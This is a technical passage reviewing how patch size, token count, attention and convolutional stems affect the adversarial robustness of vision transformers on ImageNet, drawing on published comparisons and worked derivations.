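Croce and Hein suggest that separate patches reduce the dimension of the input in a way that makes l-infinity and l2 attacks more alike, but they did not test this or vary the patch size. Their experiment shows that the effect of the first layer can depend on the norm of the attack and on the activation function, so the result of comparing patch sizes under l-infinity might not hold for other attacks.

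### What a ranking of robust ImageNet models can show

Comparing models on a leaderboard such as RobustBench is one possible way to look for the effect of patch size. The following table lists some of the strongest published transformers alongside weaker ones. The figures come from the papers, so newer leaderboard entries may exceed them. *MIMIR* does not list patch sizes or resolutions in its comparisons, so for its models the table gives the usual values for each architecture.

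| Model | P | R | N | Parameters (millions) | Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 14 | 336 | 576 | about 1,000 | web images and ImageNet | 71.0 |
| ViT-H/14, AdvXL | 14 | 336 | 576 | 632 | web images and ImageNet | 69.8 |
| Swin-L, *MIMIR* | 4, then merged | 224 | 3,136 falling to 49 | about 200 | ImageNet | 59.7 |
| ViT-B, *MIMIR* | 16 | 224 | 196 | 87 | ImageNet | 54.3 |
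| ViT-B, Singh and colleagues | 16 | 224 | 196 | 87 | ImageNet | 50.3 |
| XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 16 | 224 | 196 | 104 | ImageNet | 47.6 |
| ViT-B, Mo and colleagues | 16 | 224 | 196 | 87 | ImageNet | 34.6 |

The models with more than 196 tokens are at the top of the table, but they are also the largest, and the top two had by far the most training data and the highest resolution. Because parameters, data, resolution and token count all rise together, a regression on these rows could not reliably separate their effects on robustness. Patch size hardly varies among the plain ViTs, and reducing it from 16 to 14 pixels at a fixed resolution would increase the token count by less than a third.

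The models in the three ViT-B rows have the same patch size, token count, resolution and number of parameters, and all were trained on ImageNet, but their robust accuracy ranges from 34.6% to 54.3%. Since the training recipe alone can change robust accuracy by about 20 points, any effect of patch size would have to be very large to be visible in a list like this.

### Patch size in normally trained models

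In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) directly compared 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches in ViT-B and ViT-L models trained without adversarial training, using the same input resolution. The 32-pixel patches produce a quarter as many tokens.

The clearest difference appeared under spatial attacks, which shift and rotate the image instead of slightly changing its pixel values. For each of 1,000 images, the attacker tried all 2,511 combinations of nine horizontal shifts, nine vertical shifts and 31 rotations, and succeeded if the model misclassified any of them. The shifts went up to 16 pixels in each direction and the rotations up to 30 degrees. Models with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as ResNets of similar size, while those with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy.

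This makes sense if a model loses accuracy when an object falls differently across the patch boundaries. A 16-pixel shift moves an object by exactly one patch in a ViT-B/16, so the contents of the object's patches stay the same but move over by one position. In a ViT-B/32, the same shift moves the object by half a patch and changes the content of every patch it covers. But the smaller shifts change the patch contents in both models, so alignment cannot be the whole explanation.

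Models with 16-pixel patches identified object shapes less often than models with 32-pixel patches in a test where shape and texture conflicted. The test's 1,280 images combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that larger patches preserve more of an object's shape. With enough pre-training data, smaller patches still improved performance on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, even though earlier research had linked weaker reliance on texture to better performance on distorted images.

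They also ran gradient attacks with an l-infinity budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, but their conclusions from these attacks are about model size and the amount of pre-training data, not patch size. The budget had to be small because normally trained transformers have almost no resistance to these attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that a normally trained ViT-B/16 had a robust accuracy of 39.8% under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, about a sixteenth of 4/255. At 4/255, normally trained ViTs and ResNets both score zero. A difference between patch sizes at such small budgets would be weak evidence about models adversarially trained to resist much larger ones.

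### Clean accuracy down to single pixels

The most thorough study of patch size measures only clean accuracy. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) shrank patches from 16×16 pixels to 1×1 at three input resolutions. They used DeiT-Base, a ViT-Base with a well-known training recipe, for sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, and Adventurer-Base, which replaces attention with a mechanism whose compute grows linearly with the number of tokens, for longer ones. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy, with the token count in brackets.

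| Model | R | P = 16 | P = 8 | P = 4 | P = 2 | P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 64 | 68.2 (16) | 76.9 (64) | 80.1 (256) | 80.8 (1,024) | 81.3 (4,096) |
| DeiT-Base | 128 | 78.1 (64) | 81.0 (256) | 82.3 (1,024) | 82.9 (4,096) | – |
| Adventurer-Base | 224 | 82.6 (196) | 83.9 (784) | 84.3 (3,136) | 84.5 (12,544) | 84.6 (50,176) |

Accuracy rises with every reduction in patch size, but the gains shrink quickly. With 224-pixel inputs, going from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches adds 1.3 points. Going from 8-pixel patches to single pixels adds another 0.7 points and takes 64 times as many tokens.

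The two DeiT rows also help separate the effects of patch size, token count and resolution, because they share four token counts. With 64 tokens, the model classifies 76.9% of images correctly at 64 pixels and 78.1% at 128. At all four counts, doubling both the resolution and the patch size adds between 0.9 and 1.6 points. Going from 16 to 64 tokens adds 8.7 points with smaller patches and 9.9 with a larger image. Clean accuracy therefore depends much more on the number of tokens than on whether they come from smaller patches or a larger image, at least until the model has a few hundred.

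If robust accuracy followed the same pattern as clean accuracy, smaller patches would help most on small images. Shrinking patches from 4 pixels to 2 on CIFAR-10 raises the token count from 64 to 256, and the same increase adds 3.2 points of clean accuracy in the 64-pixel row. A ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels already has 196 tokens, so it would have less to gain.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to keeping information that is lost when large patches are compressed into tokens. This cannot fully explain the gains for DeiT-Base, because its tokens have as many entries as a 16×16-pixel patch has color values, so the patch embedding can in principle keep all the information. The model may also benefit from comparing smaller regions through attention, or simply from doing more computation per image.

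### Do the clean gains carry over to robust accuracy?

There are good reasons to doubt that smaller patches improve robust accuracy. They may help a model pick up fine, low-contrast detail, but an attacker with a perturbation budget of 4/255 can erase or imitate much of that detail, so adversarial training should teach the model to ignore it. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that models with smaller patches rely more on texture, although their models were not adversarially trained.

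Other design choices have helped clean accuracy and hurt robustness. With heavy augmentation and low weight decay, XCiT-S12 reached 80.5% clean accuracy in ordinary training, compared with 79.0% under the lighter recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues, but it was much less robust when trained adversarially. The heavy recipe also improved ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by 2.2 points in ordinary training, but left it with near-zero accuracy in adversarial training.

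On the other hand, fitting every image within the perturbation budget is harder than fitting only the unaltered images, so robust models tend to need more capacity. If smaller patches help mainly by adding computation, they could help more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. AdvXL's pre-training experiments, which added tokens by using larger images, fall between these possibilities, since clean and robust accuracy rose almost in proportion.

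If the same held for smaller patches, a robust model that keeps about 70% of its correct answers under attack would gain roughly one point of robust accuracy from halving the patch size from 16 to 8. This estimate comes from ordinary training at 224 pixels, where this change adds 1.3 points of clean accuracy for Adventurer-Base and 1.7 for DeiT-Base. A one-point gain is close to the sampling error on RobustBench's 5,000 images, so detecting it reliably would probably take the full validation set and several training runs at each patch size.

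## How a perturbation passes from pixels into tokens

Experiments have not settled whether smaller patches help a transformer keep its accuracy under attack, but there is a simple argument that they should. A 16 × 16 pixel patch puts 768 values into one token. An l-infinity attacker can shift each value slightly in the harmful direction, and the shifts add up inside the token. An 8 × 8 patch has only 192 values, so less can build up.

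This arithmetic is correct but incomplete, because an image contains four times as many smaller patches as larger ones, and the picture's content also adds up over a patch.

### The largest shift in one token entry

The weights that the patch embedding uses to compute one entry of a token form a filter, w, over the patch's 3P² values. As in the fast gradient sign method, the largest shift comes from moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

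$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i w_i \delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A fair comparison between patch sizes needs filters of equal strength, so suppose each has an l2 length of 1. If the weights cover the whole patch and follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8/√(3P²). Adding up 3P² of them gives

$$\text{largest shift} \approx 0.8\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{3P^2}$$

This is about 22ε for 16-pixel patches and 11ε for 8-pixel patches. With the usual budget of 4/255, the shifts are 0.35 and 0.17.

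Random noise doesn't build up like this. If the attacker chose +ε or −ε at random for each value, most of the changes would cancel, and the output would typically move by about ε at either patch size. A larger patch therefore increases the effect of a well-aimed perturbation relative to a random one.

The effect of patch size also depends on the norm. Under an l2 budget, the output of a filter of length 1 can change by at most the l2 length of the perturbation in its patch, whatever the patch size. Under an l1 budget, the best attack changes the values with the largest weights. These weights are larger in a small patch because the same filter length is spread over fewer weights, so smaller patches could be a disadvantage.

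### Four times as many tokens

Halving the patch size halves the largest shift in each token but quadruples the number of tokens. If the attacker targets the same filter in every patch, the squared shifts add up to

$$N \cdot (0.8\,\epsilon)^2 \cdot 3P^2 = 0.64\,\epsilon^2 \cdot 3R^2$$

because NP² = R². The patch size cancels. At 224 pixels the total is about 96,000ε², whether it comes from 196 tokens that each move by 22ε or from 784 that each move by 11ε.

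Whether patch size changes the perturbation's effect on later layers depends on how those layers combine the tokens. If they take a plain average of the filter's output over all tokens, an attacker who pushes every token the same way can move that average by 22ε with the large patches and 11ε with the small ones. If they take a weighted sum whose weights have an l2 norm of 1, the attacker can move it about equally far with either patch size.

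The image's own content also adds up across a patch. If a patch is uniformly 0.1 brighter than average, every pixel contributes in the same direction to the output of an equal-weight filter that measures brightness. In fine texture of the same contrast, the light and dark values line up with a filter's weights no better than chance, so their contributions mostly cancel.

| | P = 16 | P = 8 |
|---|---|---|
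| Response to uniform brightness | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| Largest shift of the brightness filter at 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Typical response to fine texture | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest shift of the texture filter at 4/255 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

For brightness, the response is 6.4 times the largest shift at both patch sizes, so the larger patch is no worse. For texture, the ratio falls from 0.58 with 8-pixel patches to 0.29 with 16-pixel patches. The build-up therefore hurts mainly filters that respond to fine detail, although a filter that matches the texture exactly across the whole patch would keep the same ratio as the patch grows.

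These numbers illustrate the mechanism using assumed weights, and trained models may behave differently. Training doesn't hold filters at length 1, and adversarial training should favor a small sum of absolute weights. The calculation also treats one filter at a time. A token in ViT-Base has 768 entries, each with its own pattern of positive and negative weights, so no single perturbation is the worst for all of them. The model normalizes each token before attention, so the shift's size relative to the rest of the token matters more than its absolute size. A convolutional stem would need a different calculation because its filters overlap.

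### Two routes through attention

A perturbation in one patch stays in that patch's token until the first attention layer, where every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the scaled dot product of i's query and j's key, and the output for token i is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik})}$$

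where $Z_{ij}$ is the score, $\alpha_{ij}$ the attention weight and $v_j$ the value vector. An altered token can influence the others through its value or through the weights.

Extra tokens weaken the first route. If attention is spread evenly over 197 tokens, including the class token, each output receives 1/197 of the altered value. With 8-pixel patches, that share falls to 1/785.

Adding tokens weakens an attack through a token's value much more than an attack through its attention score. Suppose all the other tokens have equal scores, and the attacker wants the altered token to receive 90% of the attention. With 197 tokens, its score must exceed the others by ln(9 × 196), or about 7.5. With 785 tokens, the required lead is 8.9. Having four times as many tokens cuts the influence of the value to a quarter but raises the required lead by only 1.4.

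Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, examined when such a takeover is possible. They generated random tokens and let an attacker change only one, aiming to make at least 95% of the queries give it an attention weight of 0.99 or more. The attacker could succeed with a smaller change when the query and key weights were larger, the vectors were longer, or the average of the inputs was further from zero. When the average is far from zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a single key towards the query cluster raises its score with nearly every query.

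Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. The largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices measures how strongly they can amplify an input. In the first layer of a trained ViT-B, this value was 61, compared with 0.8 at random initialization.

Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues split the gradient of an attention layer into one part that passes through the values and another that passes through the weights. The part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, because the exponential function in the weights is often nearly flat. Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore adds a term that directly raises the scores of the altered token.

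An l-infinity attack on the whole image changes every token. Averaging over N tokens shrinks these changes by a factor of about √N if they point in unrelated directions (14 for 196 tokens, 28 for 784), but not at all if they point the same way. The attacker can choose the directions, so a large number of tokens does not by itself protect the model.

### Is spread-out attention harder to attack?

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, argue that attention is more robust when each token draws on many others. They define a layer's attention degree as the average number of tokens each output token attends to. They study the detection of defects in industrial parts and abnormal regions in medical scans, not ImageNet classification.

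Their argument asks how large an input change δ the attacker needs to produce a chosen change in the layer's output. They arrive at

$$\|\delta\| \le \lambda_{\max}\,\|U\|$$

where U depends on the chosen change and on how the attack alters the attention weights, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the pseudo-inverse of the attention matrix. If each token attends only to itself, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1. When attention is spread out, it is generally larger, and Nafez and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

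This is a heuristic because the inequality gives only an upper bound on the required perturbation, and a higher bound does not prove that the attacker needs a larger perturbation. Perfectly even attention is a counterexample, since the layer passes on the whole shift if the attacker shifts all tokens by the same vector.

The experiments support the idea better than the derivation does. Nafez and colleagues sorted brain scans into five groups by attention degree in the last layer, and the groups with higher degrees lost less accuracy under PGD. The scans may have differed in other ways, such as how easy the abnormal region was to see. A more direct test added a term to the training loss that spreads attention more evenly by raising small attention weights. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, the area under the ROC curve for detection rose from 60.7% to 71.1% under a 1,000-step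 attack at 8/255, and fell from 89.3% to 88.1% on unaltered images. Random guessing gives 50%. More spreading was not always better, since making the term five times as strong lowered the result under attack to 64.1%.

This method uses token count only to set a threshold. The extra term acts on attention weights below 1/N, the weight each of the N patches would have if attention were uniform. The argument does not imply that uniform attention is harder to attack over 784 tokens than over 196.

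### A theory with a budget for every token

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes adversarial training mathematically in a very small transformer with one attention layer. The model averages that layer's outputs over the tokens and passes the result to a fixed linear layer. "Benign overfitting" means that a model fits its noisy training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data.

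In the artificial data, one token of each image contains a signal vector μ that identifies the class, and the remaining tokens contain only random noise. The attacker may change each token by up to τ in l2 norm. As with an l-infinity budget, changing one token does not reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

The outcome depends on how τ compares with the length of the signal, ‖μ‖:

- If τ is well below ‖μ‖, the model learns to direct its attention to the signal token, much as in training without attacks.
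- If τ is closer to ‖μ‖ but still below it, the attention weights stay near 1/N, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal relative to the noise and about N times as many training steps.
- If τ is at least ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same stages in a simulation with two tokens. When τ was 2% of ‖μ‖, attention settled on the signal token. At 10%, attention stayed nearly even between the two tokens, although the training loss still fell to zero. At 50%, training failed, even though τ was still well below the value at which the theorem rules out success.

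Evenly spread attention seems less desirable here than in PatchGuard. It arises because the perturbations prevent the model from learning which tokens to attend to, and it makes the model train more slowly and need cleaner data.

The main theorem assumes a constant token count, N, while other quantities, such as the number of values per token, become large. N multiplies the training time in the second case and appears in an upper limit on how far an attack can move the output, roughly N‖W_V w_O‖τ, where W_V and w_O are the value matrix and the weights of the final layer. But the final formula for robust error does not contain N. Attention weights sum to one, so if they stayed fixed, the output could move by at most ‖W_V w_O‖τ at any token count. The factor of N in the upper limit is therefore not evidence that extra tokens do harm.

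An l-infinity budget of ε allows an l2 change of up to ε√d in a token with d values. If the tokens are raw patches, this limit is 13.9ε for 8-pixel patches and 27.7ε for 16-pixel ones, the same doubling as in the patch embedding. The norm of a signal that fills the patch at constant contrast also doubles, so the ratio of perturbation to signal, τ/‖μ‖, does not change. A small detail with a fixed total strength does not grow, so its ratio is twice as large in the 16-pixel patch.

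The theory is still a weak basis for choosing a patch size, because it assumes that the whole signal is in one token, whereas cutting a photograph into smaller patches spreads an object over more tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested a pre-trained ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, training only its last attention layer. More training images and less noise improved robustness, as the theory predicts, but these experiments did not test the effect of patch size.

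### Moving an attack by one pixel

The patch grid matters for localized attacks because the attacker can cover one transformer patch exactly. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compares DeiT-small, which uses 16-pixel patches, with a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe. Neither had adversarial training. The attack replaced one 16 × 16 square of each image with an optimized pattern. Among images that both networks had classified correctly, it fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% and the ResNet-50 on 30.6%. With two squares, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%.

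Cutting the image into patches does not by itself explain this, because MLP-Mixer, which cuts it the same way but has no attention, was fooled only 31.4% of the time. Swin transformers, which use windowed attention, were about as robust as convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues also improved robustness, with little loss of clean accuracy, by dividing the attention scores by a constant greater than 1, which makes the weights more even. In the earlier example with 197 tokens, dividing the scores by 2 would reduce the altered token's share from 90% to about 18%.

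Finished attacks were then moved to new positions without being optimized again. On DeiT-tiny, the fooling rate was about 29% after a shift of 16 pixels, which places the pattern exactly on the neighbouring patch, and about 2.5% after a shift of one pixel. On a ResNet-18, the rate was below 1% after either shift.

The patch embedding explains the difference. After a shift of 16 pixels, every value in the pattern is still multiplied by the same filter weight, and only the position embedding and the surrounding image change. After a shift of one pixel, each value is multiplied by the weight meant for its neighbour, so a pattern that the attacker matched to the signs of the weights acts more like random noise.

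This makes attacks that are already optimized fragile, but an attacker doesn't have to align the square with the patch grid. When Gu and colleagues placed the square at random and optimized its pattern for that position, the pattern still fooled DeiT-small 47.9% of the time.

### The grid matters less after adversarial training

In their 2022 work on architecture components, Croce and Hein compared the two placements with a more thorough search. One set of 16 × 16 squares covered single patches, at all 196 positions. The other set was centred on the 169 points where four patches meet, so each square covered a quarter of each of the four. They optimized the square at every position for 20 steps, then continued with the most promising 20% for another 480. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 ImageNet images. Adversarial training used l-infinity perturbations of 4/255.

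| Model | Training | On the grid | Between patches | Both placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XCiT-S | ordinary | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| DeiT-S | adversarial | 24.7 | 22.5 | 21.4 |
| XCiT-S | adversarial | 20.4 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 15.3 | 17.4 | 14.5 |

On the normally trained DeiT-S, squares on the grid reached a much higher loss than squares between patches, although both placements eventually fooled the model on every image. This difference in loss did not appear on the adversarially trained DeiT-S, where squares between patches were slightly more effective, by 2.2 points.

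The ResNet-50 is a useful control because it doesn't cut the image into patches. Its two results differ by 2.1 points in the opposite direction, so a gap of this size can come from chance or the choice of positions. The results don't clearly show that attackers gain from aligning with a robust transformer's patch grid.

On the adversarially trained models, the best attack positions also shifted to the parts of the image that identify the object. Croce and Hein also found that the class token's attention in the normally trained DeiT-S was mostly sparse and similar across attention heads, while in the robust one different heads focused on different parts of the object. A meaningless square in the corner may thus be less effective against a robust model, so an attacker may have to cover or alter the object itself.

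### One altered token among 196 or 576

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked models at two resolutions with a square of the same size, which gives a rough test of dilution. The square covered exactly one 16×16-pixel patch in the top left corner, so the attacker always controlled 768 values. The models had no adversarial training.

| Model | R | N | Share of the image altered | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
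|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 224 | 196 | 0.51% | 85.0 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B | 384 | 576 | 0.17% | 86.4 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 224 | 196 | 0.51% | 82.0 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B | 384 | 576 | 0.17% | 82.0 | 40.6 |

DeiT-B kept far more accuracy at the higher resolution, as expected from dilution, but ViT-B kept almost none, even though only one of its 576 tokens was attacked. The ViT-B result fits the fact that an attacker needs only a slightly larger lead when the token count rises.

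The DeiT-B result may also partly reflect a weak attack. The 224-pixel version kept 36.0% accuracy under a plain gradient attack and 13.1% under Attention-Fool, and Croce and Hein later reduced it to 0% with a different loss and optimizer. They did not report results for the 384-pixel version, so its 40.6% might also fall under their attack.

A related experiment kept the resolution at 224 pixels and shrank the square inside its patch. ViT-B's robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 6.3% with a 12 × 12 square and to 50.1% with an 8 × 8 square. An attacker who controls an 8 × 8 corner controls a quarter of the patch's values and can change the output of a filter with spread-out weights by about a quarter as much. This reflects how a perturbation builds up inside a token, but it does not show that models with 8-pixel patches are safer. In such a model, the 8 × 8 square would control a whole token,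 and a 16 × 16 square aligned with the grid would control four of 784 tokens, the same share as one of 196.

### Localized and l-infinity attacks can rank models differently

A localized attacker can change 768 values by any amount, while an l-infinity attacker can change all 150,528 by at most 4/255. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Patch-Fool* that moving between these extremes can reverse which of two models is more robust. Their attack selects the patch that receives the most attention in an early layer, then optimizes that patch's pixels to cause an error and attract still more attention.

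Fu and colleagues attacked a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50, neither of them adversarially trained. When they altered one patch with no limit on the size of the changes, robust accuracy was 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for the ResNet-50. When they limited each change within the patch to 8/255, DeiT-S was more robust, at 66.8% against 51.2%. Which model was more robust also depended on where the altered pixels were. With 0.5% of the image's pixels altered, all in one patch, DeiT-S scored 7.9% and the ResNet-50 24.0%. When the same number of altered pixels was spread over the whole image, DeiT-S scored 3.6% and the ResNet-50 0.2%.

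Gu and colleagues disagree about the small budget, where they still found the transformer weaker. Changes of about 8/255 in one patch fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and a ResNet-18 on only 2.9%. Gu's group trained both networks with the same recipe, whereas Fu's used the official models and chose the patch position for each image. The ranking may therefore depend on training and position as much as on architecture.

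The two kinds of attack also seem to take different routes through the network. In an example from Fu and colleagues, 20 steps of PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.003 hardly changed the attention maps of DeiT-S, while their localized attack changed them a great deal. Yet PGD reduced the model's accuracy from 79.5% to 11.4%. It probably worked mainly through the values, which matches the gradient measurements of Lovisotto and colleagues. If gradient attacks also fail to exploit the attention weights in adversarially trained transformers, the usual tests may somewhat overstate these models' l-infinity robustness.

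Adversarial training against l-infinity attacks partly carries over. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti, the smallest DeiT, and a ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Attack | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 60.1 |
| PGD on the whole image, 2/255 | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| One patch | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Two patches | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Four patches | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Without adversarial training, the transformer scored 4.0% and the ResNet-18 scored 12.7% under the one-patch attack, so the transformer gained more from the training. The remaining one-point difference is within the sampling error of a test on 2,500 images. The ResNet-18 has a clear lead when the attacker controls two patches, but the transformer leads under the whole-image attack.

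Croce and Hein's robust models show a similar mismatch, though the architectures rank differently. XCiT-S had higher l-infinity robust accuracy than DeiT-S (41.7% against 35.6%) but lower accuracy under localized attacks (18.7% against 21.4%). The ResNet-50 was slightly better than DeiT-S under l-infinity attacks, at 36.7%, but much worse under localized attacks, at 14.5%. A patch size that protects a model from one kind of attack could likewise fail to protect it from the other.

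## Replacing the patch cut with overlapping convolutions

A convolutional stem changes how a vision transformer makes its tokens but not how many it makes. A ViT-S with 224-pixel input has 196 tokens with or without the stem, and an attacker can alter the same 150,528 input values. Any difference in robust accuracy between the two versions therefore cannot be due to token count or resolution.

Singh and colleagues adversarially trained several such pairs, and the stem raised the l-infinity robust accuracy of their vision transformers by 1.6 to 5.2 points. It is less clear whether the gain comes from removing the coarse 16×16 cut or from something else the stem adds.

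### Four small convolutions instead of one cut

The patch embedding of ViT-S is a single linear map from the 768 values of a 16×16 patch to a token of 384 entries. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (Xiao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) replaced this map with a short stack of 3×3 convolutions. As in XCiT, each convolution halves the grid's height and width, so four of them turn a 224-pixel image into the usual 14 × 14 tokens.

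| Layer | Grid | Values per position | Values in total | Pixels behind each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 | 1 × 1 |
| Convolution 1 | 112 × 112 | 48 | 602,112 | 3 × 3 |
| Convolution 2 | 56 × 56 | 96 | 301,056 | 7 × 7 |
| Convolution 3 | 28 × 28 | 192 | 150,528 | 15 × 15 |
| Convolution 4 | 14 × 14 | 384 | 75,264 | 31 × 31 |

After each convolution, Singh and colleagues apply a normalization layer, which rescales the features, and the smooth activation function GELU. Neighbouring tokens are centred 16 pixels apart but each draws on 31 × 31 pixels, so they share a strip 15 pixels wide, whereas tokens from the patch cut share no pixels. Each filter in the first layer covers at most 27 values, so a perturbation cannot build up over a whole patch in one step, though its effects can still compound through the four layers.

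Xiao and colleagues removed one transformer block to offset the stem's added compute. Singh and colleagues kept all the blocks, so the stem increases compute by 8.1% for ViT-S, from 4.61 to 4.99 GFLOPs per image, and by 2.0% for ViT-B.

### Gains against seen and unseen attacks

The table gives each model's percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, first with its patch cut and then with a convolutional stem. The attack budgets are 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 75 for l1. All the models were trained only against l-infinity perturbations of 4/255.

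| Model | Original cut | Epochs | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 16×16 | 300 | 69.2 → 72.5 | 44.0 → 48.1 | 37.5 → 50.4 | 15.1 → 26.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 16×16 | 300 | 69.0 → 70.2 | 44.2 → 45.9 | 36.6 → 49.2 | 14.9 → 27.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4×4 | 300 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 48.6 → 49.5 | 38.0 → 48.4 | 14.9 → 24.5 |
| ViT-M | 16×16 | 50 | 71.7 → 72.4 | 47.2 → 48.8 | 49.0 → 50.6 | 29.2 → 28.1 |
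| ViT-B | 16×16 | 50 | 73.3 → 74.4 | 50.0 → 52.6 | 52.1 → 54.4 | 33.1 → 31.2 |

Under l-infinity attack, ViT-S correctly classifies about 200 more of the 5,000 test images, a far larger gain than chance would produce. If the fraction of clean accuracy retained under attack had stayed constant, better clean accuracy would account for about half of that gain, but only 0.7 of the 2.6 points that ViT-B gained.

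The gains against l2 and l1 attacks are much larger in the small models, but they shrink in ViT-M and ViT-B, where l1 robust accuracy falls. Part of the improvement in ViT-S may reflect a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues also tested another group's ViT-S with plain patches, which scored 41.4% under l2 and 21.8% under l1 attacks despite an l-infinity robust accuracy of only 36.6%. A small transformer with plain patches can therefore exceed the low l2 and l1 figures in the table.

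It is also unclear how much of the ViT-B gain would remain after longer training. ViT-B with the stem reached 54.7% accuracy under l-infinity attacks after 250 epochs, but Singh and colleagues did not train a patch version for that long. The closest comparison is a ViT-B that other researchers trained for 300 epochs with a different recipe, which reached 53.5%.

### Five stems for ViT-S

To choose a design, Singh and colleagues compared five convolutional stems for ViT-S. All five produce 196 tokens, but they differ in width and in how early they shrink the image. Some use 7×7 filters with a stride of four, which reduce the grid from 224 to 56 positions per side in one layer.

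| Stem | Grid after first layer | GFLOPs | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patch cut | 14 × 14 | 4.61 | 65.1 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| Four halvings, standard widths | 112 × 112 | 4.99 | 68.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 |
| Four halvings, narrow middle layers | 112 × 112 | 4.71 | 64.8 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| Two quarterings | 56 × 56 | 4.78 | 64.5 | 40.3 | 46.2 | 32.3 |
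| One quartering, two halvings, one layer at constant size | 56 × 56 | 4.84 | 64.7 | 40.4 | 46.4 | 32.6 |
| Two quarterings, two layers at constant size | 56 × 56 | 4.81 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |

Every stem improves l2 robust accuracy by 8 or 9 points and l1 robust accuracy by at least 10. The l-infinity gain falls from 4.1 points with the standard stem to about 1 point or less when the first layer shrinks the image to 56 × 56, while the l1 gain grows from 10.5 points to about 16.

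The last stem in the table removes the coarse 16×16 cut but adds only 0.1 points of l-infinity robustness, which is evidence against the idea that the cut itself limits l-infinity robustness. Removing the cut does seem to be enough to improve robustness against l2 and l1 attacks.

Under l-infinity attack, the model with the narrow stem still correctly classifies 63.4% of the images it gets right without an attack. This is almost the same as with the standard stem (63.7%) and well above the patch cut (60.2%). The 2.2-point difference in robust accuracy between the two stems therefore comes almost entirely from clean accuracy.

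All five stems started from random weights while the transformer blocks after them were pre-trained, which may exaggerate the differences between the stems. In a similar comparison for ConvNeXt-T, differences in l-infinity results between stems nearly disappeared when Singh and colleagues gave them ordinary training first.

### Does a coarser cut do more harm?

If large patches hurt, replacing a 16×16 cut should help more than replacing a 4×4 one. After 300 epochs, the l-infinity gains are 4.1 points for ViT-S and 1.7 for Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which both start from 16×16 patches, and 0.9 for ConvNeXt-T, which starts from 4×4 patches. The order is the same under all four training recipes that Singh and colleagues tried:

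| Training | ViT-S (16×16) | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S (16×16) | ConvNeXt-T (4×4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, 50 epochs | +2.6 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Pre-trained weights, 50 epochs | +5.2 | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| The same with heavy augmentation | +4.8 | +3.6 | +1.0 |
| The same for 300 epochs | +4.1 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

That consistency gives the idea some support, but these networks differ in more than the size of the cut. ConvNeXt-T's replacement stem has two convolutions instead of four and adds 2.9% to the compute instead of 8% or more. Later layers also matter, since the two networks with identical cuts differ by 2.4 points in their gains after 300 epochs, three times the gap between Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-T. Both ConvNeXts mix neighbouring positions with convolutions throughout the network, so they may benefit less from a stem that does the same.

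The pattern also does not extend to l2 attacks, where the 300-epoch gains are 12.9, 12.6 and 10.4 points. Judged by these gains, a 4×4 cut is nearly as harmful as a 16×16 one.

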